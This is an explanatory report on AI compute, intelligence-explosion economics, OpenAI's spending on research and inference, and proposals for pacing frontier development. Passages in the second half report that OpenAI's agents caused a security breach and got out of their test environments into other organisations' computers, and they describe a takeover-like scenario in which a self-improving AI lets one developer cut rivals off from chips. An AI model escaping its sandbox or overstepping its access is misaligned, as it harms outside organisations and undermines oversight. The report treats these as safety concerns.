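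In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If the laboratories responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs must be good substitutes.

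Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead counted frontier experiments, dividing research compute by the compute that a laboratory's largest models needed. Compute was getting cheaper, but frontier models were growing so quickly that each experiment became more expensive. An elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

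In their theory, AI research can take off on fixed hardware if the elasticity is above 1 and improvements do not become harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is below 1, this can happen only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If improvements did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

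There is little reason to be confident in either number. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every laboratory in every year. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, which makes it hard to estimate how laboratories responded to the price of those experiments. The version with raw compute uses better data, but adding the size of the frontier models completely changed its result, which should not have happened if it were correctly specified. In a later forum discussion, Whitfill suggested that the elasticity might also fall over time, so that an explosion could start and then fizzle out.

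Compute also limits how quickly developers can train each new generation of models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists training time, which can run to months, and the limit on experiments as major obstacles to an explosion on fixed hardware. It finds plausible workarounds for both, but buying more chips is a more direct remedy. If the work divides well, ten times as many chips can finish the same training run in about a tenth of the time.

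### Task length and OpenAI's research compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that OpenAI's research compute had grown at almost the same rate as the time horizon of AI models. Time horizon is a measure of capability used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. In the paper's data, it had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. To calculate research compute, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated OpenAI's spending on training and experiments from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, excluding the cost of serving customers, and converted dollars into operations.

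Two trends can grow together without either causing the other, so the paper adds a theory. Time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve through experiments that use compute. In the long run,

growth in time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective training compute rises by 1 per cent. λ measures how much extra experiments speed up the discovery of better algorithms, and β measures how quickly further discoveries get harder. If all three stay constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

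To check that ε is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms were nearly the same but the compute varied. As compute increased about 10,000-fold, task length rose along roughly the same slope. The researchers estimated ε at 0.45, so doubling the training compute without changing the algorithms lengthened the tasks by about 37 per cent. The slope flattened a little for the largest models, partly because Meta had trained its larger Llama models on no more text than the smaller ones.

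The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumes that compute keeps growing at its 2029–30 rate afterwards. On that path, compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete a month-long task half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. For AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

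This is the clearest empirical support for the critics. If the theory is right, OpenAI's chip purchases largely set the pace of its progress, and the limit on compute growth that Altman discussed in 2023 would have slowed that progress considerably. If research compute could grow by at most 50 per cent a year, task length would double about every 20 months.

But the theory assumes the point in dispute, that compute for experiments is the only input to better algorithms. Under that assumption, no number of AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their forecast holds only until a software-driven takeoff begins, if one does. If the model also includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Including millions of AI researchers could change the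 result much more.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses METR figures in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023, about 50 per cent faster. For the theory to hold exactly, growth in research compute must have sped up by as much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year, compared with the roughly 3.3-fold growth that the earlier doubling time implies. This suggests a smaller change, although the total includes chips serving customers. Better training methods, or help from AI itself, may account for the rest. The spending projections behind the forecast also predate OpenAI's contracts with AMD, Broadcom and Amazon, so the slowdown it assumes after 2028 may not happen on that schedule.

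### Acceleration on fixed hardware

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 examine whether AI research could keep accelerating without new hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a chain of three links, in which more research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress sustains itself if the product of the three links' strengths is greater than 1.

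They could put rough numbers on two links. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and found that it rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows 2.7-fold, or 15 points for a tenfold increase. They assumed that better algorithms help as much as more compute does. The product of the links then exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15 per cent, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15.

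The remaining link is the hardest to measure. Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues compared this with a 16-point rise in the index since February 2025. That works out to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point, well short of the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth 19 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the numbers a loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

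If the estimate is right, software alone could not sustain a takeoff in 2026, and faster progress depended on more hardware. The paper describes a loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which make AI more capable. Friar described the same cycle at OpenAI as a business plan. With this loop, progress can sustain itself even if the software chain falls short of 1. Critics of OpenAI's expansion therefore have their best case if this estimate is right, even though it looks the most reassuring about AI research alone. Cunningham and colleagues, however, expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly.

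There is evidence that some better algorithms help only in large training runs. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. With compute at 10 and algorithms at 100, capability is 100, and improving the algorithms further does not raise it. Doubling the compute raises capability to 400. A developer in that position would have good algorithms it lacked the compute to use fully, so a large new data centre could cause a jump in capability. But laboratories may have found algorithms of this kind only because they expected to keep scaling up. Researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for and find other kinds.

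Another result weakens the fear that developers could turn more chips directly into large numbers of AI researchers. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model and measured how much they achieved as it spent more on them. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding improvements as spending rose. As long as that is true, a developer gains little from running ten times as many agents on the same problem.

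Tadepalli, an economist at the research group GovAI, reaches a less settled conclusion. His model has two requirements for an explosion on fixed hardware. AI must take over research tasks quickly enough, or the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. The compute needed to run AI must also fall quickly enough, or a fixed number of chips is spread ever more thinly over the tasks AI has taken on. Each requirement is a ratio that must exceed 1. His central estimate for the first ratio is 3.45, well above 1. His estimate for the second is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

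Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this is not a probability of an explosion. The figure depends heavily on how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws where costs fell most slowly, and in 85 per cent of the fifth where they fell fastest.

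Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 is close to the 0.5 in the worked example, where a hundred times the labour barely doubled the output. The two results are compatible because his figure concerns different research tasks, and AI takes over more of them as it improves, so the human bottleneck shrinks, whereas every experiment in the worked example still needed compute. Tadepalli leaves out the compute that experiments and training require, so his model cannot settle the dispute between Davidson and Epoch AI. If those needs are hard to get around, explosions on fixed hardware are less likely than in his draws.

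Neither of his two requirements depends on the number of chips. In this model, once AI can do research, doubling a developer's hardware therefore does not change how likely an explosion is. But the developer has twice as many AI researchers from the first day, so an explosion, if one is possible, goes faster.

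## Whether the limit covered only model-building, and how OpenAI divides its compute

The limit Altman discussed in 2023 was on compute for creating new models, so it may not apply to most of OpenAI's data centres. If OpenAI builds them mainly to serve ChatGPT's users, its compute purchases do not conflict with what he said. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI said that "every dollar we invest in AI infrastructure goes to serving" the people and businesses that rely on ChatGPT.

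This reading of Altman's words is sound, because answering a customer's question does not create a new model. But it reconciles the purchases only with the sentence on limits. The overhang argument was about how much hardware exists when AGI arrives, which includes chips that serve customers. The reading also depends on the claim that OpenAI uses most of its new compute for inference.

### Spending in 2024 and 2025

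OpenAI rented nearly all its compute in 2024, so its cloud bills are a fair guide to how it used that compute. Press reports, based on documents OpenAI showed investors that September, put the bills at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled that figure to $2 billion. It also counted the $3 billion for training as research, for a total of $5 billion.

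Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A 120-day run on 65,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $374 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share for all the released models together at 9.6 per cent of research compute spending, or about $480 million.

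| Use of compute in 2024 | Estimated spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, unreleased models, synthetic data and other research | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

Creating new models therefore accounted for almost three quarters of the bill. The guess about accounting makes little difference to that share, which would be 69 per cent without any adjustment and 80 per cent if OpenAI spread the research bill over four years. A larger weakness is that the documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably accounted for more than 9.6 per cent of the computation.

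Final training runs also used a minority of research compute at two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their finances when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai.

Serving users took a much larger share in 2025. OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026), so they would have risen from $1.8 billion to about $7.2 billion. Epoch AI cites media reports that OpenAI spent a total of $16 billion on cloud compute. That leaves about $8.8 billion for research, close to the $9 billion OpenAI had projected and consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion that research and inference each took roughly half.

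The best evidence that OpenAI was expanding to serve its users is that inference accounted for about $5.4 billion of the $9.2 billion increase in its compute bill in 2025. Some of that $5.4 billion reflected higher prices rather than more chips, because demand exceeded OpenAI's expectations and it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. But spending on research compute also grew, by 75 to 80 per cent. The 50 per cent ceiling used as an example earlier would have limited research spending to $7.5 billion instead of about $9 billion. Because chips improved, the amount of research computation grew faster than the spending.

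Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers, and OpenAI's figures exclude this compute. Epoch AI thinks including it would add about 25 per cent to OpenAI's total, and 50 per cent at most. With the extra 25 per cent, research's share of the 2025 total would fall from 55 to 44 per cent. It is debatable whether to include Microsoft's compute, because OpenAI shares in the revenue from those machines but does not control them.

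OpenAI's accounts don't clearly show how it divides its compute. The company spent $34 billion in 2025, including $19 billion on research and development, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?* (2026). If research compute cost only about $9 billion, the rest of the research and development budget went on salaries and other things. Inference costs are also hard to identify. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) had to separate the cost of running models for free users from their estimate of sales and marketing.

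### Plans for 2026 and later

OpenAI's projections suggest a shift back towards research. The Decoder, citing internal documents that The Information obtained, reports that in early 2026 OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training that year and around $65 billion in 2027. OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, of which nearly $440 billion, or about 66 per cent, would go to training.

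The $32 billion is 64 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. If "training" here includes experiments, as it probably does, spending on research compute would grow about 3.6-fold in a year, while spending on other compute would grow 2.5-fold, from $7.2 billion to $18 billion. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different documents, and OpenAI has since changed its plans. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) does not split the later total of $856 billion through 2030 between training and inference.

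On these projections, the claim that every dollar goes to serving users is false if "serving users" means inference. The claim could also mean that OpenAI builds models in order to sell them, so research spending eventually benefits users. That may well be true, but then building models counts as serving users, and compute for serving users is no longer a separate category that a limit on model-building could exempt.

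A company's revenue can grow quickly while most of its compute still goes to research, as Anthropic's did in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold from the same months of 2025, but the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold, while compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. Inference took at most 27 per cent of the compute bill, down from 44 per cent, partly because Anthropic couldn't serve all the demand it had. OpenAI may divide its compute differently, but its revenue also pays for research, so fast-growing demand for its products is poor evidence that inference will use most of its new chips.

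### Why GPT-5 probably needed a smaller run than GPT-4.5

A limit on the largest training run would be very different from a limit on all research compute. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT models until it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that the final training run for GPT-5 very likely used less compute than the run for its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

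The explanation is the balance between pre-training, the first stage on large bodies of text, and post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found new ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. These methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

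Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would match its performance, cutting the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could then add more post-training and outperform GPT-4.5 at tasks such as coding while still spending far less on the run.

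OpenAI could have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and experimentation. Each trial takes longer and needs more chips on a larger model, good post-training tasks take time to design, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

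The estimates for individual models are uncertain, often by a factor of five or more.

| Model | Estimated compute in the final run, in operations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> |
| GPT-4o | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Early reasoning models (o1, o3) | A further 1 to 30% of the compute behind the model they started from |
| GPT-4.5 | About 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
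| GPT-5 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown |

The first three rows are Epoch AI's ranges. The GPT-4.5 figure is based on the same 65,000 chips and 120 days as before, assuming the chips averaged 30 per cent of their peak speed.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be brief. On one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. In the round numbers above, $2 million of post-training would become $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight, matching the earlier spending on pre-training. After that, larger models would again need larger budgets, and Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

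OpenAI's later disclosures fit that forecast but don't confirm it. Altman told TIME that on pre-training "we fell behind where we wanted to be", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced its September 2026 flagship model, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Having fallen behind on pre-training and then bet heavily on it, OpenAI probably did a larger training run than GPT-5's, but neither statement gives a size. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that it had limited data on the training compute of closed models released after early 2025.

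The dip also affects overhang in the newer sense, the room to scale up training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Compared with a cluster of 65,000, OpenAI's room to enlarge its biggest run using only its own chips grew from about sixfold to 27-fold while it was training a smaller model. Epoch AI warned that growth in training runs "could come back with a vengeance" for this reason.

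### The largest run or all research compute

Whether OpenAI's growth in 2025 would have broken a limit like the one in Altman's sentence depends on what the limit covers. The last column of this table again assumes a ceiling of 50 per cent growth a year.

| What the limit counts | Change from 2024 to 2025 | Within the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| The largest final run | Probably fell | Yes |
| All research compute, by spending | Rose by 75 to 80% | No |
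| All compute, including inference, by chips in use | Rose about 4.5-fold | No |

Altman's wording favours the middle row. He wrote of training runs elsewhere in the same paragraph, but used the broader term "compute used for creating new models" for the limit. He may not have chosen the words that carefully, but creating a frontier model requires experiments.

A cap on the size of the largest training run would not have prevented OpenAI from building GPT-5, because OpenAI had found a better method through experiments and needed only a smaller run to produce a better model. Rivals can also use such discoveries, and Denain and Wu point out that if most of the spending goes to exploration, a competitor that learns what worked can repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost.

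A cap on run size would still slow progress by more than its small share of the budget suggests, at least in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. Before they simplify it, their formula for growth in time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, has a separate term for each kind of research compute:

growth in time horizon = ε × (growth in final-run compute + λ/β × growth in experimental compute)

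Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so growth in training compute and growth in experimental compute count almost equally. Time horizon would grow 51 per cent more slowly if a limit froze the size of final training runs but let experiments grow as before, and 49 per cent more slowly if it froze only experiments. They merge the two terms by assuming that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, which was probably untrue of OpenAI in the year it released GPT-5.

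If the limit covers all research compute, OpenAI was expanding what Altman thought developers might have to restrain. The claim that its data centres fall outside the limit would then be true only of the part that serves users. That part was about half in 2025 and, on OpenAI's projections, will be nearer a third.

### Inference as part of model-building

Dividing compute between training and serving customers assumes that someone can tell the two apart, which was easier in 2023. Pre-training is one long job on thousands of chips, while serving customers involves many short, separate jobs. Reinforcement learning combines training with inference, the kind of computation used to serve customers, because the model has to generate many attempts at a task before it can learn from the good ones. Generating those attempts is a large part of the work.

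An inspector could measure a limit in arithmetic operations or in chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning, which involves inference and so uses them less efficiently. A limit in arithmetic operations would therefore count an hour of reinforcement learning as less than an hour of pre-training on the same chips, giving developers a reason to shift towards reinforcement learning. A limit in chip-hours would avoid this but would need a rule for which hours count.

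Synthetic data raises a similar problem. A developer can train a model on text written by a larger one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute used to train the larger one. If not, a developer could make the official total for its new model look small by using most of the compute on an earlier one.

Research agents make the distinction even less clear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) measures how much the company's researchers use coding agents, which are models that write code, run experiments and fix faults with little supervision. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. In total, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Until June, agents had done less work than people.

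Researchers' use of inference was still a small part of the budget. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers who each used an average of $2,000 of inference a day, 250 days a year, that would cost $1 billion at customer prices. This is about 3 per cent of the $32 billion OpenAI planned to spend on training in 2026, and its own cost would be lower than the list price. But agent use was rising quickly, and if agents take over more of the research, inference will make up more of the compute used to create models.

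On a plain reading of Altman's sentence, the limit covers inference by research agents, but an outside inspector would find that inference hard to identify. Two racks of chips could be running the same coding model while one repairs a customer's website and the other repairs the software for OpenAI's next training run. Their electricity use would look much the same, so the inspector would need to see who was giving the instructions and what the code was for. That is much more intrusive than measuring electricity use.

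Different hardware could restore some of the division. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, writes that training a frontier model and running a fast agent "place different demands on infrastructure". OpenAI has designed an inference chip called Jalapeño and planned to begin installing it by the end of 2026. In tests on three public models, its peak text output per watt was 1.5 to 1.9 times that of the commercial systems OpenAI compared it with. Chips like this are better evidence that OpenAI intends to serve users than any statement about infrastructure spending, but they are not proof, because a chip that runs models efficiently could also produce attempts for reinforcement learning or run research agents.

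Companies also have good commercial reasons to keep their chips interchangeable. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides how much goes to training, research and customers. If OpenAI works similarly, any estimate of how it divides its compute applies to a past period, and OpenAI could change the division in the next one.

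### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI's September data include a rare measurement of how a developer's use of compute shifts when it restricts one kind of work. On 20 July 2026, after its own agents caused a security breach, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, OpenAI required its researchers to run the model Astra only in more secure environments, because it might have dangerous hacking abilities.

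In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. OpenAI reported that the rise offset about 85 per cent of the fall. It did not publish the size of the two groups, but the three percentages are enough to work out their relative size. Let A be Astra's allocation before 7 August and B the allocation of all the other models. Then

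0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so B is about 2.9 times A. The other models already had nearly three times as many chips as Astra. If the total was 100 before the restrictions, the figures for each group are as follows.

| Models | Before 7 August | The week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The restrictions cut Astra's share from about a quarter to a tenth, but total use fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI thought this was consistent with researchers moving their work to other models, and said colleagues had described doing so. It concluded that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise".

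The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) said the compute "moved rather than stopped", and treated this as a measure of how much a safety restriction achieves even in a company that wants it to work. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI restricted Astra to keep a possibly dangerous model in secure surroundings, and work on the model did fall by more than half. The company's total research barely changed, but the rule was not designed to reduce it.

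The data are also thin, covering only reinforcement learning at one company for one week. The starting point was unusual, because most of the Astra work between 20 July and 6 August tested the new safety and security measures. Teams had also been adapting their work to the July controls, so some of the growth in other models could have been a recovery that would have happened without the August restrictions.

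The chips moved from one kind of model-building to another. OpenAI published nothing to show that it moved chips between serving customers and research, which matters most to anyone who hopes to limit one and leave the other free. Such a move would probably be harder than switching between two reinforcement-learning jobs, because it could slow service for paying customers, and a large pre-training run could require chips with fast enough connections between them.

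Within research, though, chips could be reassigned in a week. A shared limit on the largest run, or on a named class of models, would let a developer do what OpenAI's researchers did in August and give the chips to the next most useful project. Under a limit on all research compute, the developer could only give them to customers or leave them idle, and an inspector would have to check that the customers' chips were not running experiments.

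## Whether OpenAI has sought a shared limit

Altman wrote in 2023 that developers might need to agree to limit the growth of compute, but he did not say when that would be or who would propose it. By September 2026, he and OpenAI's chief scientist both thought the industry needed to slow down. In November, OpenAI proposed common limits on how capable AI models become, with no limit on compute.

### OpenAI's positions from 2023 to 2025

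Altman discussed a compute threshold before Congress in May 2023, but only as a way to decide which developers to regulate. He told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety rules. Asked where to set the threshold, he said that one based on compute would be easiest to apply, but that he would prefer one based on capabilities because it would be more accurate. Such a licence would not limit how fast its holders could increase their compute.

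Altman was less receptive to proposals to slow down. In 2023 he publicly rejected a widely signed letter calling for a pause in AI development because he thought it missed technical nuance, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models above a threshold of training compute and cost, arguing that the federal government should set such rules.

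By 2025 OpenAI was asking the federal government to help it build faster. In March it sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan, asking for relief from state AI laws and for policies to speed up the construction of data centres and power supply. In October it urged the White House to aim for 100 gigawatts of new electricity capacity a year across the country, about 50 times the capacity of OpenAI's own compute that year. OpenAI's emphasis in these proposals had moved from licensing to construction, but they are only its best-known approaches to officials, and it may have brought up a limit on compute elsewhere.

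None of this contradicts OpenAI's 2023 statement, which was conditional. OpenAI could say that a limit was not yet needed.

### The pauses and the call for coordination

That answer became harder to give in the summer of 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed. That same month, Altman said he had spoken to White House officials about the "need" to pace development, Ghaffary and Metz reported in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*. Pachocki's signature gave the petition senior support within OpenAI, but it did not commit the company to anything.

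OpenAI then slowed some of its own work, after its agents got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. In August, it announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it tightened security, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The slowdown included the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman later said this pause had "a real competitive cost".

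The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will give something up for safety. But they were temporary, and OpenAI paused alone, whereas the 2023 sentence was about an agreement. The pauses also restricted how OpenAI used its chips, not how many it ordered. OpenAI signed the lease on the Ohio campus in the same month it announced the first pause.

Pachocki (2026) went further than any of this in *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on 6 September. He argues that no laboratory has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He dates his own alarm to mid-2023, within months of Altman's statement on compute, when an internal project first convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He recalls spending that night at the office with a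 colleague, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetime.

He expected OpenAI to hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but thought that "broader interventions are required", according to The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared "safety bars", standards a developer must meet before it continues. These would develop from the companies' own safety policies, and auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce them. He also wanted regulators to make laboratories publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, reads him as expecting this within a few years.

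In AI research, "scaling" usually means training with more compute, so Pachocki's essay is closer to the February 2023 sentence than anything else OpenAI published in 2026. But he made continued scaling depend on progress in safety and set no ceiling on chips or training runs, so a developer that met the safety standards could scale at any speed.

A few days later, Altman told employees that OpenAI might pace its development, perhaps together with other laboratories, and warned that some might refuse. OpenAI had also asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to a Wired report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*. This is the clearest sign that OpenAI was seeking an agreement and not just recommending one, because it would have had little reason to ask whether a joint slowdown was legal if it never expected to take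 part in one.

Then, on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, but agreed only in general terms with the steps that would slow development. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this fell short of endorsing the whole plan.

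At the end of September, OpenAI and five other technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Altman later described it as an agreement to set standards and best practices for safety, and said he hoped the companies could use it to discuss common limits.

### "Pacing 2.0"

In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed. One, which OpenAI had first suggested in May 2023, was an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, would merge the leading laboratories into one organisation, like the European physics laboratory CERN. In the "Eliezer plan", named after Yudkowsky, one developer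 builds a self-improving AI first and becomes rich enough to cut its rivals off from AI chips. Altman called that outcome "terrible" and said he had included it only for completeness, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026). He apparently favoured the inspectorate and planned to settle on a position within a year.

OpenAI worked on the related question of when an AI system becomes too powerful to develop or release safely, under the internal name "Pacing 2.0". A post by The Information, reproduced in Jagran Josh's *Why Sam Altman Rejects GPU Monopoly for Safe AI Development*, describes its aim as limiting AI systems that can keep improving themselves. According to Inc. Russia, Altman complained to employees that there were few proposals for a "speed limit" on AI and almost none that would work. He added that OpenAI must not lose ground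 to its rivals in the meantime.

The inspectorate is the only idea from OpenAI's 2026 discussions that gives anyone a role in overseeing compute. Infobae reports that it would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor how much compute the world uses. The monitoring of compute may not come from Altman's talk, because Inc. Russia mentions tracking compute when it describes the agency that OpenAI proposed in 2023. Monitoring is much weaker than a limit, but an inspectorate that knew how much compute each developer had would make a limit possible later. Altman's third scenario shows that he regards control over chips as a source of overwhelming power.

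OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already setting up a smaller body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. They hoped to launch it by early 2027 but had not yet agreed on key questions about how it would work.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on capability needs a measure of capability, and the founders' proposal of May 2023 did not have one. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki offered a candidate in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came the probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on up to p<sub>N</sub>, then

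log-perplexity = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a model gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/4. Its log-perplexity on the pair is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, so it was about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own computer code. Pachocki published the scores for models going back to GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, and matched some of them to abilities that appeared at about the same time. The middle columns of the table below convert his figures, assuming they use natural logarithms, as researchers normally do.

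| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Converse fluently |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
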